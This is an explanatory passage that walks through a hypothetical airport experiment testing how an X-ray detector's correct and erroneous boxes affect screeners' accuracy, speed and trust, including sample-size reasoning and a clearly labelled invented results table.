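Suppose an airport is considering a detector that draws boxes around possible prohibited items in X-ray images. It recruits 300 screeners and assigns them by lot to six groups of 50. After some practice, everyone judges the same 200 images, half of which contain an item, and decides whether to open or clear each bag. The groups see different marks:

- **No marks.** This is the unaided baseline.
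- **The detector's own marks**, at the setting the airport plans to use.
- **Corrected marks**, with a well-placed box on every item and no other boxes.
- **Misplaced boxes.** These are the corrected marks, except that 20 boxes cover only half of the item.
- **False alarms.** Twenty harmless bags also get a box.
- **Missed targets.** Twenty items have no box.

The group that sees the detector's own marks shows whether the product helps, and the groups that see planted errors explain that result. Each kind of error needs its own group because a screener who has seen a mixture can't say how much each kind changed her trust. Accuracy alone wouldn't require separate groups, since the airport can split it image by image.

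Using the same images for every group lets the airport compare aided and unaided accuracy on the images the detector got wrong. All groups should also answer in the same way and give the same number of answers per question. Shi and colleagues had to correct problems with both before publishing. On one set of questions, they had about seven answers per question from unaided people and three from the other groups, which made the unaided group look better than it was. On another set, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because of formatting, compared with 0.08% in one of the aided groups.

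The airport records accuracy and time for every image. Screeners who see marks rate their trust from 0 to 100 after practising with ten good examples, and again after the 200 images. They then judge another 100 images, ten of them with errors, first without marks and then with them. Their answers without marks are the first answers that RAIR and RSR require. This round comes last so that it can't affect the trust ratings.

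The airport also has to decide in advance how small a difference in trust is too small to matter. It chooses ten points. If *δ* is that limit and *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings, the number of people needed per group is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

This gives the equivalence test an 80% chance of succeeding if there is truly no difference. With a standard deviation of 16, as in the fish experiment with shifted boxes, the airport needs 44 people per group, so 50 are enough. A limit of five points would require about 175 per group.

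The table shows what the results might look like. **All of its numbers are invented.**

| Marks | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, detector right | Accuracy, detector wrong | Unaided accuracy on those same errors | Seconds per image | Trust before → after | RAIR / RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | – | – | 6.0 | – | – |
| Detector's own | 92% | 96% | 60% | 70% | 5.0 | 62 → 57 | 0.79 / 0.88 |
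| Corrected | 96% | 96% | – | – | 4.5 | 62 → 66 | 0.80 / – |
| Misplaced boxes | 96% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 6.8 | 62 → 64 | 0.79 / – |
| False alarms | 93% | 95% | 78% | 86% | 5.9 | 61 → 43 | 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Missed targets | 92% | 97% | 45% | 74% | 4.6 | 63 → 54 | 0.84 / 0.72 |

Screeners are 12 points more accurate and a second faster with the detector's own marks than with no marks. But when the detector errs, they do 10 points worse than they would alone.

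False alarms lower screeners' trust by 18 points, compared with 9 for missed targets. But missed targets reduce accuracy more, by 29 points on the affected images, compared with 8 for false alarms. If an airport tuned the detector to maximize screeners' trust, it would show fewer boxes and more weapons would get through.

Misplaced boxes leave overall accuracy about the same but make screeners slower than with no marks. Final trust is 2 points lower with them than with corrected marks. With a standard deviation of 16, the 90% interval for that difference is about −7 to +3, within the ten-point limit, so the airport can call trust equivalent in the two groups. The airport could instead use a Bayesian analysis, like the one of the seabed operators' performance. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses one to support its finding that the form of AI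 assistance made no difference to trust.

The RSR for missed targets helps explain the damage. Screeners find 74% of these targets on their own. When they answered first and then saw no box, they kept 72% of their correct answers, which would leave them finding about 53% of the targets. In the main session they found only 45%. The difference suggests that some screeners never searched the unmarked bags properly, and that asking for an answer before showing the boxes might help.

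Finally, the airport has to adjust the results for the error rates it expects in service, because it planted far more errors in the test. Suppose the detector will miss 5% of items, and screeners find 98% of the items it marks. Out of every 100 items, screeners find about 23 more because of the boxes and lose between one and two because of the detector's misses. Experts who find 95% of items alone would gain 2.9 and lose 2.5, so the detector would barely help them.

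The calculation assumes that screeners will still find 45% of the items the detector misses once misses are rare. They may search less carefully by then, so the airport should keep sending test bags through after it installs the detector, including some with items the detector is known to miss.
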